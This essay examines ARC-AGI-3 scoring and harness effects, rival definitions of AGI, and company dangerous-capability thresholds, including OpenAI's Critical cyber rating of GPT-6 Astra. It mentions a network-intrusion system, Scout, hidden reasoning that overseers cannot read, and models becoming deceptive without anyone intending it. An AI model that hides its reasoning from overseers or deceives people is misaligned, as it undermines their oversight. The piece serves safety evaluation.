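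Suppose a system completes four levels of such a game and gets stuck on the last.

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | System's moves | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 50 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | not completed | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 4.47, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives a score of 30% for the game. Without the squaring, it would be 43%. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 10/15 here. A system's overall score is the average of its scores on all the games. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level.

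In April 2026 the foundation changed the human baseline for each level from the second-best player's result to the median result among players who finished the level. Suppose five people finish a level in 18, 20, 26, 31 and 45 moves. The change raises the baseline from 20 to 26, so a system that takes 40 moves now scores 42% instead of 25%.

ARC Prize gives luck as the reason. In at least one level, an early choice could put the shortest route out of reach, and nobody could know this in advance, so one lucky player could set a standard that good reasoning couldn't match. The foundation also raised the cap on h ÷ a from 1 to 1.15, so that a player who was ahead on most levels could make up for a poor result on one.

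Together the changes added only about half a percentage point to scores at the time. They matter more now that models are near the top of the scale, because they determine what "human level" means on this test. The median for each level excludes people who gave up on it, so the baseline is harder to match than the average person's performance but easier to match than the best people's.

### From under 1% to 100%

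At the launch in March, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.5%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.4% and GPT-5.4 with 0.2%. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the foundation reviewed 160 of their games and attributed their low scores to three recurring reasoning errors.

GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. By then it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a 1970s problem about networks. ARC Prize's *Results* also gives GPT-5.6 a score of 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. Two tests built on the same definition of intelligence gave nearly opposite impressions of the same model. An assessor who took the 7.8% as a sign of a weak system would have been badly wrong about what it could do.

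In September the foundation tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra. It scored 62.7% with the "standard" harness, which carries forward only the notes a model saves, and 99.9% with the "provider adapter", which keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes long histories. A run with the provider adapter used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That margin suggests the model would often have beaten the old second-best baseline too.

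These are the scores since July, with standard-harness figures for the last three models from Faisal:

| Model | Month | Standard harness | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon got their highest scores with the provider adapter, and Fable 5.2 presumably did too. The models' ranking depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 leads by more than ten points under the standard one, while GPT-6.2 Astra comes first in the last column. Scores are still low outside the leading companies. For example, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from October got only 6% on ARC-AGI-3, though it got 78% on ARC-AGI-2.

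Only systems that search by brute force still needed more moves than people after learning to finish the games, although the foundation had expected this of models in general. Leading models either fail to understand a game or understand it and play about as efficiently as people. If this pattern holds, counting moves adds less information than Chollet's definition suggests, because a list of completed levels would rank the leading models in much the same way. Such a list would not show how far GPT-6 Astra was ahead of the human baseline.

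### The model, or the model with its memory?

The provider adapter came after a dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), written by two staff members and published at the end of July, argued that much of the model's confusion came from the foundation's harness.

They identified two problems. The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of a game's record, including the model's earliest observations, once the record passed 175,000 characters.

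OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products, so that the harness kept the model's reasoning and summarized a long history instead of cutting it off. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level with the foundation's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's.

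OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the foundation's own September test supports it. GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points from the provider adapter. Under the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning testers allowed, while with the adapter they all lay between 96.7% and 99.9%. It seems that GPT-6 Astra could nearly always work out the games, but that under the standard harness it lost track of what it had worked out.

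But the harness explains only part of the rise since July. Under standard conditions, OpenAI's score rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra, one generation later. With reasoning retained, it rose from 38.3% on the easier public games to 99.9% on the semi-private ones.

The foundation had a good reason to start with a bare harness. People can write their own knowledge of the games into the surrounding software, and the score then partly measures that knowledge. The foundation had asked researchers to build harnesses around three public games, and then tested these on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, tr87, but stayed at 0% on another, bp35. Neither game was among the original three, so the harness helped with one that its builders hadn't targeted, and most people fail at bp35 too. The foundation's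 conclusion that these results are clear evidence that such gains don't carry over to unseen games therefore seems too strong.

OpenAI's two settings are general features that its customers already use, and they contain no advice about the games. The ARC Prize Foundation now reports results under both conditions, which it says measure different things. The standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and the foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with it. The provider adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it.

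A language model's parameters don't change while it plays, so whatever it learns about a game has to be stored in the text it can see or in saved reasoning. In Chollet's theory, the intelligent system is whatever changes its own state in response to feedback, which here is the model together with its memory. One could object that the adapter measures the memory and not the model, but removing the memory would remove part of the system that learns. The people who set the human baseline also remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier.

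*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that uses a free, open-weight model and runs for nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access. It tests guesses about a game with short bursts of moves, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. During the test, it learns only through these files and the text in the model's context window. It scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard. That is almost ten times GPT-5.6 Sol's official score in July, but the games were different and Frieder had prepared the system for this test.

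In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) got even more out of existing models. In their harness, a model writes the rules of a game as a program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan its moves. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% this way and a pair of Claude models scored 99%. These scores are somewhat inflated, because whenever a first run scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result.

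The higher figure is usually the right one for a safety assessor. Somebody who wants to misuse a model will give it the best memory available, so a test with poor memory elicits too little of what the model can do. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13%, 38% and 95% on the public games with the same parameters. In July, an assessor relying on the official score could have concluded that such models were still far from learning unfamiliar environments as people do, when they only needed a better harness.

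The standard harness has one advantage for oversight, because it makes a model record anything it will need later in notes that people can read. GPT-6 Astra wrote its notes in its own dense shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", but testers could still match them to objects on the screen. By contrast, the adapter preserves reasoning that the foundation can't see.

### What a count of moves leaves out

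Chollet's formula divides by what a system already knew and by the new information it received while learning. The number of moves is a reasonable stand-in for the new information, since each move brings one new observation, but the score doesn't account for what the system already knew.

The designers' answer is that only core knowledge helps in these games, so it shouldn't matter what else a player knows. But a company could train a model on generated practice games, much as the foundation believes happened with puzzles for the first two tests. The private games differ from the public ones partly to make this less useful, but a score alone can't show how much practice lies behind it. (The human testers weren't blank slates either. An adult who has played video games for twenty years has had relevant practice too.)

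The score also leaves out computing, although the paper *ARC-AGI-3* describes action efficiency as a single number that covers data, time, computing and risk. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% run cost about $26,000, while another run with the same harness cost almost $50,000 and scored 35%. The score does reflect data use and, within the games, risk, because a player who makes fewer moves has fewer chances to lose a life.

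Spread over 55 games, $26,000 is about $475 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, but this somewhat understates the human cost of solving a game, because people failed at many of them. At the success rate for the public games, and with the $5 bonus for each win, human pay was about $35 per solved game. GPT-6 Astra's best run, which solved nearly everything, cost about $340 per game. The gap is far wider if one counts only energy, since the electricity to match a brain's energy use during one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

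The test leaves out computing, as Chollet's formula does, but departs from the formula by making no allowance for prior knowledge. It measures how little new experience a system needs, with no limit on the resources its developers use to prepare and run it.

That is still close to what a safety assessor would want to know about Scout, the system that breaks into networks it has never seen. A network's defenders notice probing regardless of how much the attacker's training cost, so a system that can learn an unfamiliar environment in half as many moves as a person could plausibly get further before anyone raised the alarm. Cost does affect how many people could afford to run such an attack, and prices for a given level of ability can fall quickly. The games don't measure whether a system would choose to attack anything.

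### After saturation

A test is saturated when scores are so high that it no longer separates systems. With the provider adapter, ARC-AGI-3 became saturated for the leading models less than six months after its launch. Their scores still differ under the standard harness, but partly because some models take better notes than others.

ARC Prize accepts that GPT-6 Astra passed its test by building working models of unfamiliar games from few observations and achieving goals that nobody had explained. The foundation calls this meaningful progress towards generalization, but it does not call GPT-6 Astra an AGI. It had announced before any model came close to a perfect score that such a score would not prove a model was an AGI.

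It gives the narrowness of the games as the reason. They are deterministic, so the same move in the same situation always has the same result. They have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and nothing changes until the player moves. A real company network has other users, defenders who react, and faults that come and go. This limit on the claim is sensible and applies to safety assessments too. A score of 100% is good evidence that a system can learn small, closed environments quickly, but much weaker evidence that it can do the same in large, open ones.

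The foundation is working on ARC-AGI-4 and hopes to release it in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test what the organizers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. The organizers think that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has stated them formally, and they cite the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example. In September, the foundation was also considering how to test recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better version of itself. Such a test would bring the series much closer to the concerns of AI safety, because a system that improved itself could make any earlier test of its abilities out of date.

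## Human-level scores: defining general intelligence by what people can do

ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a system learns, but most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are about performance. Under these definitions, a system is an AGI once it does as well as people at enough things. They differ on which people and which things, so GPT-6 Astra looks much closer to AGI by some definitions than by others.

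According to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ["GPT-6 is already this powerful, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?"] (2026), the physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on military technology, and almost nobody noticed. Several years later Shane Legg, Hutter's co-author, suggested it as the title of a book. The researchers planning the book wanted to return to the field's original ambition, because by then people were calling spam filters "artificial intelligence". "General" meant that a machine should have many abilities, but didn't specify how many or how good they had to be.

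### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern IQ tests. Psychologists developed the theory over more than a century by giving people many different tests, finding which scores rise and fall together, and treating each cluster as an ability. The paper uses ten of these abilities and makes each worth 10 points, so a total of 100 means AGI.

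| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around limited flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
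| Long-term memory storage | Recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Say whether two words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy text against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got 29 of its 57 points from knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, where developers have plenty of training data. Neither model scored anything for storing new memories.

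This is a task-performance definition, but some of the tasks involve learning. Long-term storage, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as the ability to learn continually, is worth 10 points. Another point is for "adaptation", tested with a card-sorting game in which the player must infer an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 didn't get that point either. A system could therefore score 89 with no ability to adapt in this sense or to retain anything new.

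The scale also stops at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so GPT-5.6 Sol could gain no points for solving the cycle double cover conjecture. This is a serious limitation for a safety assessor, because abilities beyond the human range may be the most dangerous.

In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two scores. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, guesses that GPT-5.4 in an agent harness would score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, expect mostly ordinary research and engineering to close the remaining gap. Khoja, who helped write the definition, gives a 50% chance that some system will score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

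The definition specifies kinds of tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a newer model, and it is harder for a company to train on the test. But graders may disagree about, for example, whether to credit a model with remembering a grocery list that its harness had saved in a file.

### Two ways to score 90

A system that gets zero for long-term memory storage and full marks for everything else would score 90, and so would one that gets zero for hearing instead.

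The forgetful system could do almost anything an educated adult can do in one sitting, such as drafting a contract or finding the bug in a short program. It couldn't get to know a client over several months, or resume a half-finished project having learned from its mistakes. The deaf system could do both, and would mostly have trouble with phone calls and music. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem, comparing the forgetful system's condition to amnesia and recommending that the whole profile be published along with the total.

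The forgetful system could still break into a company's network if the attack fitted into one session. For an intrusion lasting weeks, it would need a harness that kept notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are costly and break down when a task requires weeks of accumulated context. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a better memory set-up, which suggests that these workarounds can be very effective over shorter periods. So a zero for memory may describe the model alone and be a poor guide to what somebody could do with it.

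Forgetting also has an advantage for safety. A system that starts every job in the same state stays closer to the one that testers examined, whereas one that keeps learning may drift, as Wang expects. An assessor would want to know about this difference, but the total of 90 does not show it.

One response is to use a different average. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, while the harmonic mean penalizes low scores more heavily still. With nine abilities at 100% and one at 10%, the ordinary average is 91%, the geometric mean is 79% and the harmonic mean is 53%. If the weak ability falls to zero, the geometric and harmonic means also fall to zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines a range of such averages and gives GPT-5 24%, compared with an ordinary average of 58% on an earlier version of the model's scores.

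The geometric mean makes sense for someone who wants an all-round worker, because the weakest ability can limit all the others. It can mislead someone who is worried about harm, because the forgetful system scores zero and can still break into a network. The highest relevant score often matters more than any average when assessing danger.

Averages can also hide differences within one ability. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, point out that two systems can have the same mean when one fails only the easiest tasks and the other fails only the hardest. They propose plotting success against difficulty and measuring generality as 1 divided by the spread of the successes. On its own, this measure can give a more capable system a lower score. By their formula, a system that solves every task up to difficulty 1 has a generality of about 3.5, while one that solves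 every task up to difficulty 2 has about 1.2. The plot is therefore more useful to an assessor than the single number.

Even a full profile of scores uses categories designed for people. No row of the table covers designing a pathogen, which takes knowledge, reasoning and reading together. Hendrycks and colleagues list "Pandemic AI" and "Cyberwarfare AI" as separate types of AI that could arrive before AGI.

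### Levels instead of a finish line

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a grid. One axis is performance:

- **Emerging:** about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better.
- **Competent:** at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- **Expert:** at least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- **Virtuoso:** at least as good as the 99th percentile.
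- **Superhuman:** better than everyone.

The other axis separates narrow systems from general ones. Morris and colleagues rated AlphaGo a virtuoso narrow system and the chatbots of 2023 emerging AGI. They thought "competent AGI" came closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

To count as general, a system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Adaptability is one requirement among many, as it is in the ten-ability score. Autonomy is on a separate scale because people decide how much to delegate to a system. This is useful for safety because the same model poses different risks when it suggests commands for an engineer to run than when it runs them itself.

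Morris and colleagues require performance across "a wide range" of tasks but don't say how many a model has to pass. Suppose a model beats 95% of skilled adults on 60 tasks out of 100 and only 20% of them on the other 40. It could be an expert AGI or only an emerging one, depending on how many of the 100 tasks it has to pass. Morris and colleagues also described what a good set of tests would be like but didn't supply one.

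Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), supplies part of what was missing by listing human mental faculties that an AGI should match and describing how to test them. The list has ten faculties, including perception and problem solving, according to *Gubernaut* (2026), a paper on control software for AI agents. Testers use questions that developers haven't seen, give the same tests to people, and show where the system falls within the range of human results. The result is a profile much like the one Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, and it doesn't depend on how the system works internally.

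### Paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is the best-known definition based on economic results. A company or government could use it to forecast job losses without deciding what intelligence is.

Economic value, however, is a poor guide to cognitive ability. Firms may replace a worker with a machine just because the machine is cheap. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft once treated AGI as an AI able to generate $100 billion in profit, and they object that iPhones generate billions without being generally intelligent. Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance researcher at the University of Sydney, adds that wages, regulation and social choices determine which work counts as valuable. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree*, Johnson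 asks why economic value should set the threshold at all.

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) is one of the closest things to a measurement of the charter definition. It consists of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers over 25 hours each on average. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects that pass.

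In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic has an interest in looking better than OpenAI, but it also reports that its own earlier model did no better than Astra.

None of these models does most of the work in the sample, and one that scored above 50% still wouldn't clearly meet the charter definition. The projects leave out physical work and jobs that depend on conversations with a client or a team, so they don't represent the whole economy. Matching a professional is also easier than outperforming one, which the charter requires. But the scores may understate what an AI can do, since one that fails a project might still do most of the work and leave a person to finish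 the rest.

### GPT-6 Astra under several definitions

The table applies each definition to one model.

| Definition | Evidence about GPT-6 Astra | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten human abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No published score | Open, with lasting memory the main doubt |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | No agreed set of tasks | Open |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | About 21% on the Remote Labor Index | Not met on this sample |
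| Acquiring any skill a human can, as efficiently (ARC Prize) | Up to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Passes the test, but the definition covers far more |

The gap between 99.9% and 21% is understandable given how the tasks differ. The games are small and have an exact goal, and a wrong move shows up at once. A freelance project can take days, and one bad file can spoil it. 虎嗅网 reports that Astra can do 12-hour jobs alone at a 50% success rate, but only 70-minute jobs at 80%. Producing a good animation also takes skill in visual design, not just the ability to learn quickly.

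Dhar and colleagues had found something similar with older models. Scores on the first two ARC-AGI tests correlated poorly with people's preferences between models and with performance on practical tasks. This is evidence against using a test of adaptability to predict useful work, but it doesn't show that the test fails to measure adaptability.

The people who argued about Astra in September 2026 mostly used different standards. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the company has not officially called Astra AGI.

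Brockman pointed to the ARC-AGI-3 result and to how fast Astra fills in forms and spreadsheets. The ARC-AGI-3 result is evidence of adaptability, while forms and spreadsheets are a small part of office work. Neither shows that Astra meets the definition in OpenAI's own charter. Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, which supplies OpenAI with chips, agreed with Brockman but gave no definition. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, does give criteria. It counts Astra as a first-stage AGI, one that builds its own tools but isn't independent, and puts it only just over the threshold on two of the three criteria.

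Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, used a much stricter standard, which required the full range of human cognitive abilities. He told Information Age that there would surely be trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. ARC Prize, whose test Brockman cited, also declined to call Astra an AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026), who also co-wrote the ten-ability definition, called the result impressive but no proof of AGI, and expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. The low score on the Remote Labor Index two months later fits his prediction, though Fable 5.2's score suggests this kind of weakness may not last long.

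Johnson rejected the claim for another reason: no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but also said it was "sort of" here. Walsh replied that the term matters a great deal to a company that has to keep raising money.

People who define AGI differently can go on disagreeing about whether it has arrived, however capable a model becomes. Continued disagreement therefore doesn't prove that AGI hasn't arrived. 虎嗅网 argues that it does, on the grounds that a real arrival would end the debate.

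### The proposal to measure speed of adaptation

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. The proposed measure is how fast the system learns new skills.

They set three requirements for a definition, and argue that the performance definitions fail at least one each:

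1. **A system must be able to meet it.** Resources are finite, so a system that spreads them over unlimited tasks has almost nothing left for each. They put the Levels of AGI definition in this category.
2. **It must be consistent.** They fault Hendrycks and colleagues, as they do Chollet, for applying the word "general" to human abilities.
3. **Testers must be able to assess it.** OpenAI's charter would need a test for every kind of valuable work, and the list keeps growing.

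Goldfeder and colleagues also think that specialized AI systems will outperform general ones in practice. They see no reason why AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins so well because its developers focused on that one problem, should also fold laundry.

The first objection is weak against human-level definitions. Morris and colleagues ask for a wide range of tasks, not an unlimited one. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the standard of an educated adult, which is clearly possible to meet because such adults exist. The second objection is mainly about the word "general", so changing the name would answer it. The third is stronger, but testers can sample jobs instead of trying every one, just as pollsters sample voters. The Remote Labor Index estimates performance from 240 projects. Its sample is imperfect, but a better one would improve the estimate.

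The strongest reply is that speed of adaptation can't replace performance, because measuring that speed requires a performance test. To find out how fast a system learns animation, a tester has to decide what counts as a good animation and check when the system can make one. The Remote Labor Index already has judges who do this. "Anything people can do" also covers more tasks than "most economically valuable work", so the proposal needs at least as many tests. Goldfeder and colleagues don't say which tasks outside human ability count as useful, so their scope has no clear upper limit.

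A single measure of learning speed would have the same problem as a single average. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* suggests that learning from few examples is probably a mix of several abilities. Learning to drive, picking up a new job, solving an ARC puzzle and finding the trick in a hard mathematical problem may have little in common. If so, a system could be quick at some and very poor at others, and testers would need to measure its speed at each separately.

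Some researchers deny that learning speed matters to intelligence. In a comment in *Nature* in early 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, with a computer scientist and a linguist, argued that AGI had already arrived. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes their argument, and readers quote parts of it. The four say that a chess master who took ten years to reach a level is as good a player as one who reached it in a year. That is true of their chess today, but if both took up an unfamiliar game, the faster learner would probably do better.

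### Which disagreements are about words?

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* offers a procedure for sorting out such disputes. Instead of adding another definition, it puts five questions to each existing one:

- Can somebody turn it into a test that a system could fail?
- Does it require breadth, fixed before the results are known?
- Does it state whether the system must act on its own?
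- Does it specify the standard, such as a median adult or an expert?
- Does it keep the same meaning over time?

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains if the answer is "yes", who certifies the result and who can change the rule. The ten-ability score and Chollet's definition do best on the five questions, with high marks on three and partial marks on two. OpenAI's charter gets partial marks on all five. The paper's only author assigned the marks, and nobody has checked whether others would give the same ones.

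The paper applies the procedure to the claim that existing systems are AGIs because they outperform an educated adult at many tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed only if its supporters could choose the tasks. The ten-ability score also uses an educated adult as the standard, but the claim failed under it because a system must match that adult across all ten abilities. The claim also failed under Chollet's definition, since the best competition entry had solved only 24% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Astra's result greatly weakens that last point, so new evidence can change some verdicts, but it can't establish which definition to use.

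A dispute is verbal if both sides would accept every test result and still disagree. Brockman and ARC Prize come close to this, since they accept the same 99.9% and differ mostly over whether that is enough to count as general intelligence. The argument over look-up tables is similar. In the comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that a big enough table of prepared answers could pass any typed test and still wouldn't be intelligent. Legg and Hutter would call it intelligent if it succeeded. No experiment could settle this disagreement, and the answer makes no difference to someone defending a computer network.

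Other parts of the dispute are factual. Testers could agree on what counts as a trivial task, then look for the ones Walsh expects Astra to fail. They could also check how often it fails on open-ended work, and whether performance on freelance projects predicts performance in ordinary jobs. Johnson's question about economic value is about what people want a definition for, rather than about words or facts, and an economist and a security team can reasonably answer it differently.

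A dispute over what "AGI" means can have practical consequences when a contract uses the term. Under OpenAI's 2019 partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI reportedly made the initial decision on whether it had reached AGI, although some of Microsoft's rights depended on the answer. In October 2025 the companies added a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration that it had. In April 2026 they changed the terms again so that the remaining payments no longer depended on technological milestones. When a reporter asked Brockman whether "Welcome to the AGI era" was an official declaration, he could reply that the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement. A safety rule that took effect "when AGI arrives" would have the same problem, because the company it was meant to restrain would have a strong incentive to argue that AGI hadn't arrived yet.

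## Dangerous-capability thresholds: measuring risk without defining intelligence

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have safety rules based on specific dangerous abilities, such as breaking into well-protected computer systems. For each ability, the rules set a capability threshold, which is the level of ability at which the company must add safeguards. The companies can apply these rules without deciding whether a model is intelligent or counts as AGI.

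### The case for dropping the word

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, advised people discussing risks to "talk about capabilities, not intelligence", as quoted in CeSIA's textbook, the AI Safety Atlas. Her reasons are that people mean different things by "intelligence", connect it with consciousness, or dismiss the risks because nobody can define it.

The textbook compares talk of undefined intelligence to the statement that a car "moved 5". Without a unit, nobody could enforce a speed limit. Its argument for measuring capabilities instead can be set out like this:

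1. The harm a system could do depends on what it is able to do.
2. A dangerous ability is just as dangerous whether the system got it by learning efficiently, by memorizing or in some other way.
3. Testers can find out which dangerous abilities a system has by giving it tasks.
4. Safety assessors should therefore measure abilities, and they don't need a definition of intelligence.

A defender of process-based definitions can accept the first premise. The second premise is true of any particular attack, but how a system acquired an ability affects which safeguards work, as with Archive and Scout.

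The third premise is the most open to dispute, because testers try only a sample of tasks, and how far the results carry over to other tasks depends on how the system acquired its skill. The argument works for dangers that somebody has thought of and can test, but it is weaker for the rest.

Talking about separate capabilities also makes them sound optional, but systems that become good at deception usually do so without anyone intending it. A chess program that learns to win may learn to feint, and a model that predicts people well is better placed to mislead them. Companies are trying to build systems that are good at nearly everything, and a list of separate abilities leaves out whatever makes them improve together. Describing capabilities this way makes the risks harder to explain to the public, but it matters less to an assessor, who can test for deception whatever its origin.

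CeSIA measures progress by estimating what share of skilled adults a system outperforms, and on what share of cognitive tasks. It suggests that a system that outperforms 90% of skilled adults on 30% of tasks might need different safety rules from one that outperforms 60% on 70% of tasks. But those figures don't show whether the 30% includes attacking networks, so the companies' thresholds, which specify the task, are more useful here.

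### Three sets of company rules

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It has two levels of concern, "High" and "Critical".

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, also from 2023, has similar thresholds. One is the ability to significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold.

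Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Testers run early-warning evaluations meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one.

The companies that wrote these rules can change them. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic revised its policy to remove its promise to pause unilaterally if safeguards fell behind. Thresholds in law, such as those in the EU AI Act, are harder for a company to change.

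### OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-protected real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-protected targets, from start to finish, given only a general goal.

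Both conditions require something new, so Archive, which looks for an old break-in that fits, would probably fail them unless its developers had trained it on unpublished flaws. OpenAI doesn't mention learning or adaptation in its definition, but an adaptable system is much more likely to have the abilities it describes.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. That possibility was enough for OpenAI to tighten security, begin monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, and pause any internal work with it that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

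OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to develop attacks from known flaws. That result couldn't settle the question, partly because the threshold concerns unknown flaws and partly because some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August 2026. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. Human experts also set Astra to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it found new flaws in both and produced working attacks.

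On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. No single score decided this, because the first condition refers to "many" systems and someone had to judge whether success against a browser and an operating system, along with the other results, was enough.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, gives a more mixed picture. On challenges involving real software and hardware, Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol at every level except the top one:

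| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Someone who took "hardened" to mean the Elite tier could reasonably have withheld the Critical rating. OpenAI made the cautious choice to apply it anyway and lost some time as a result.

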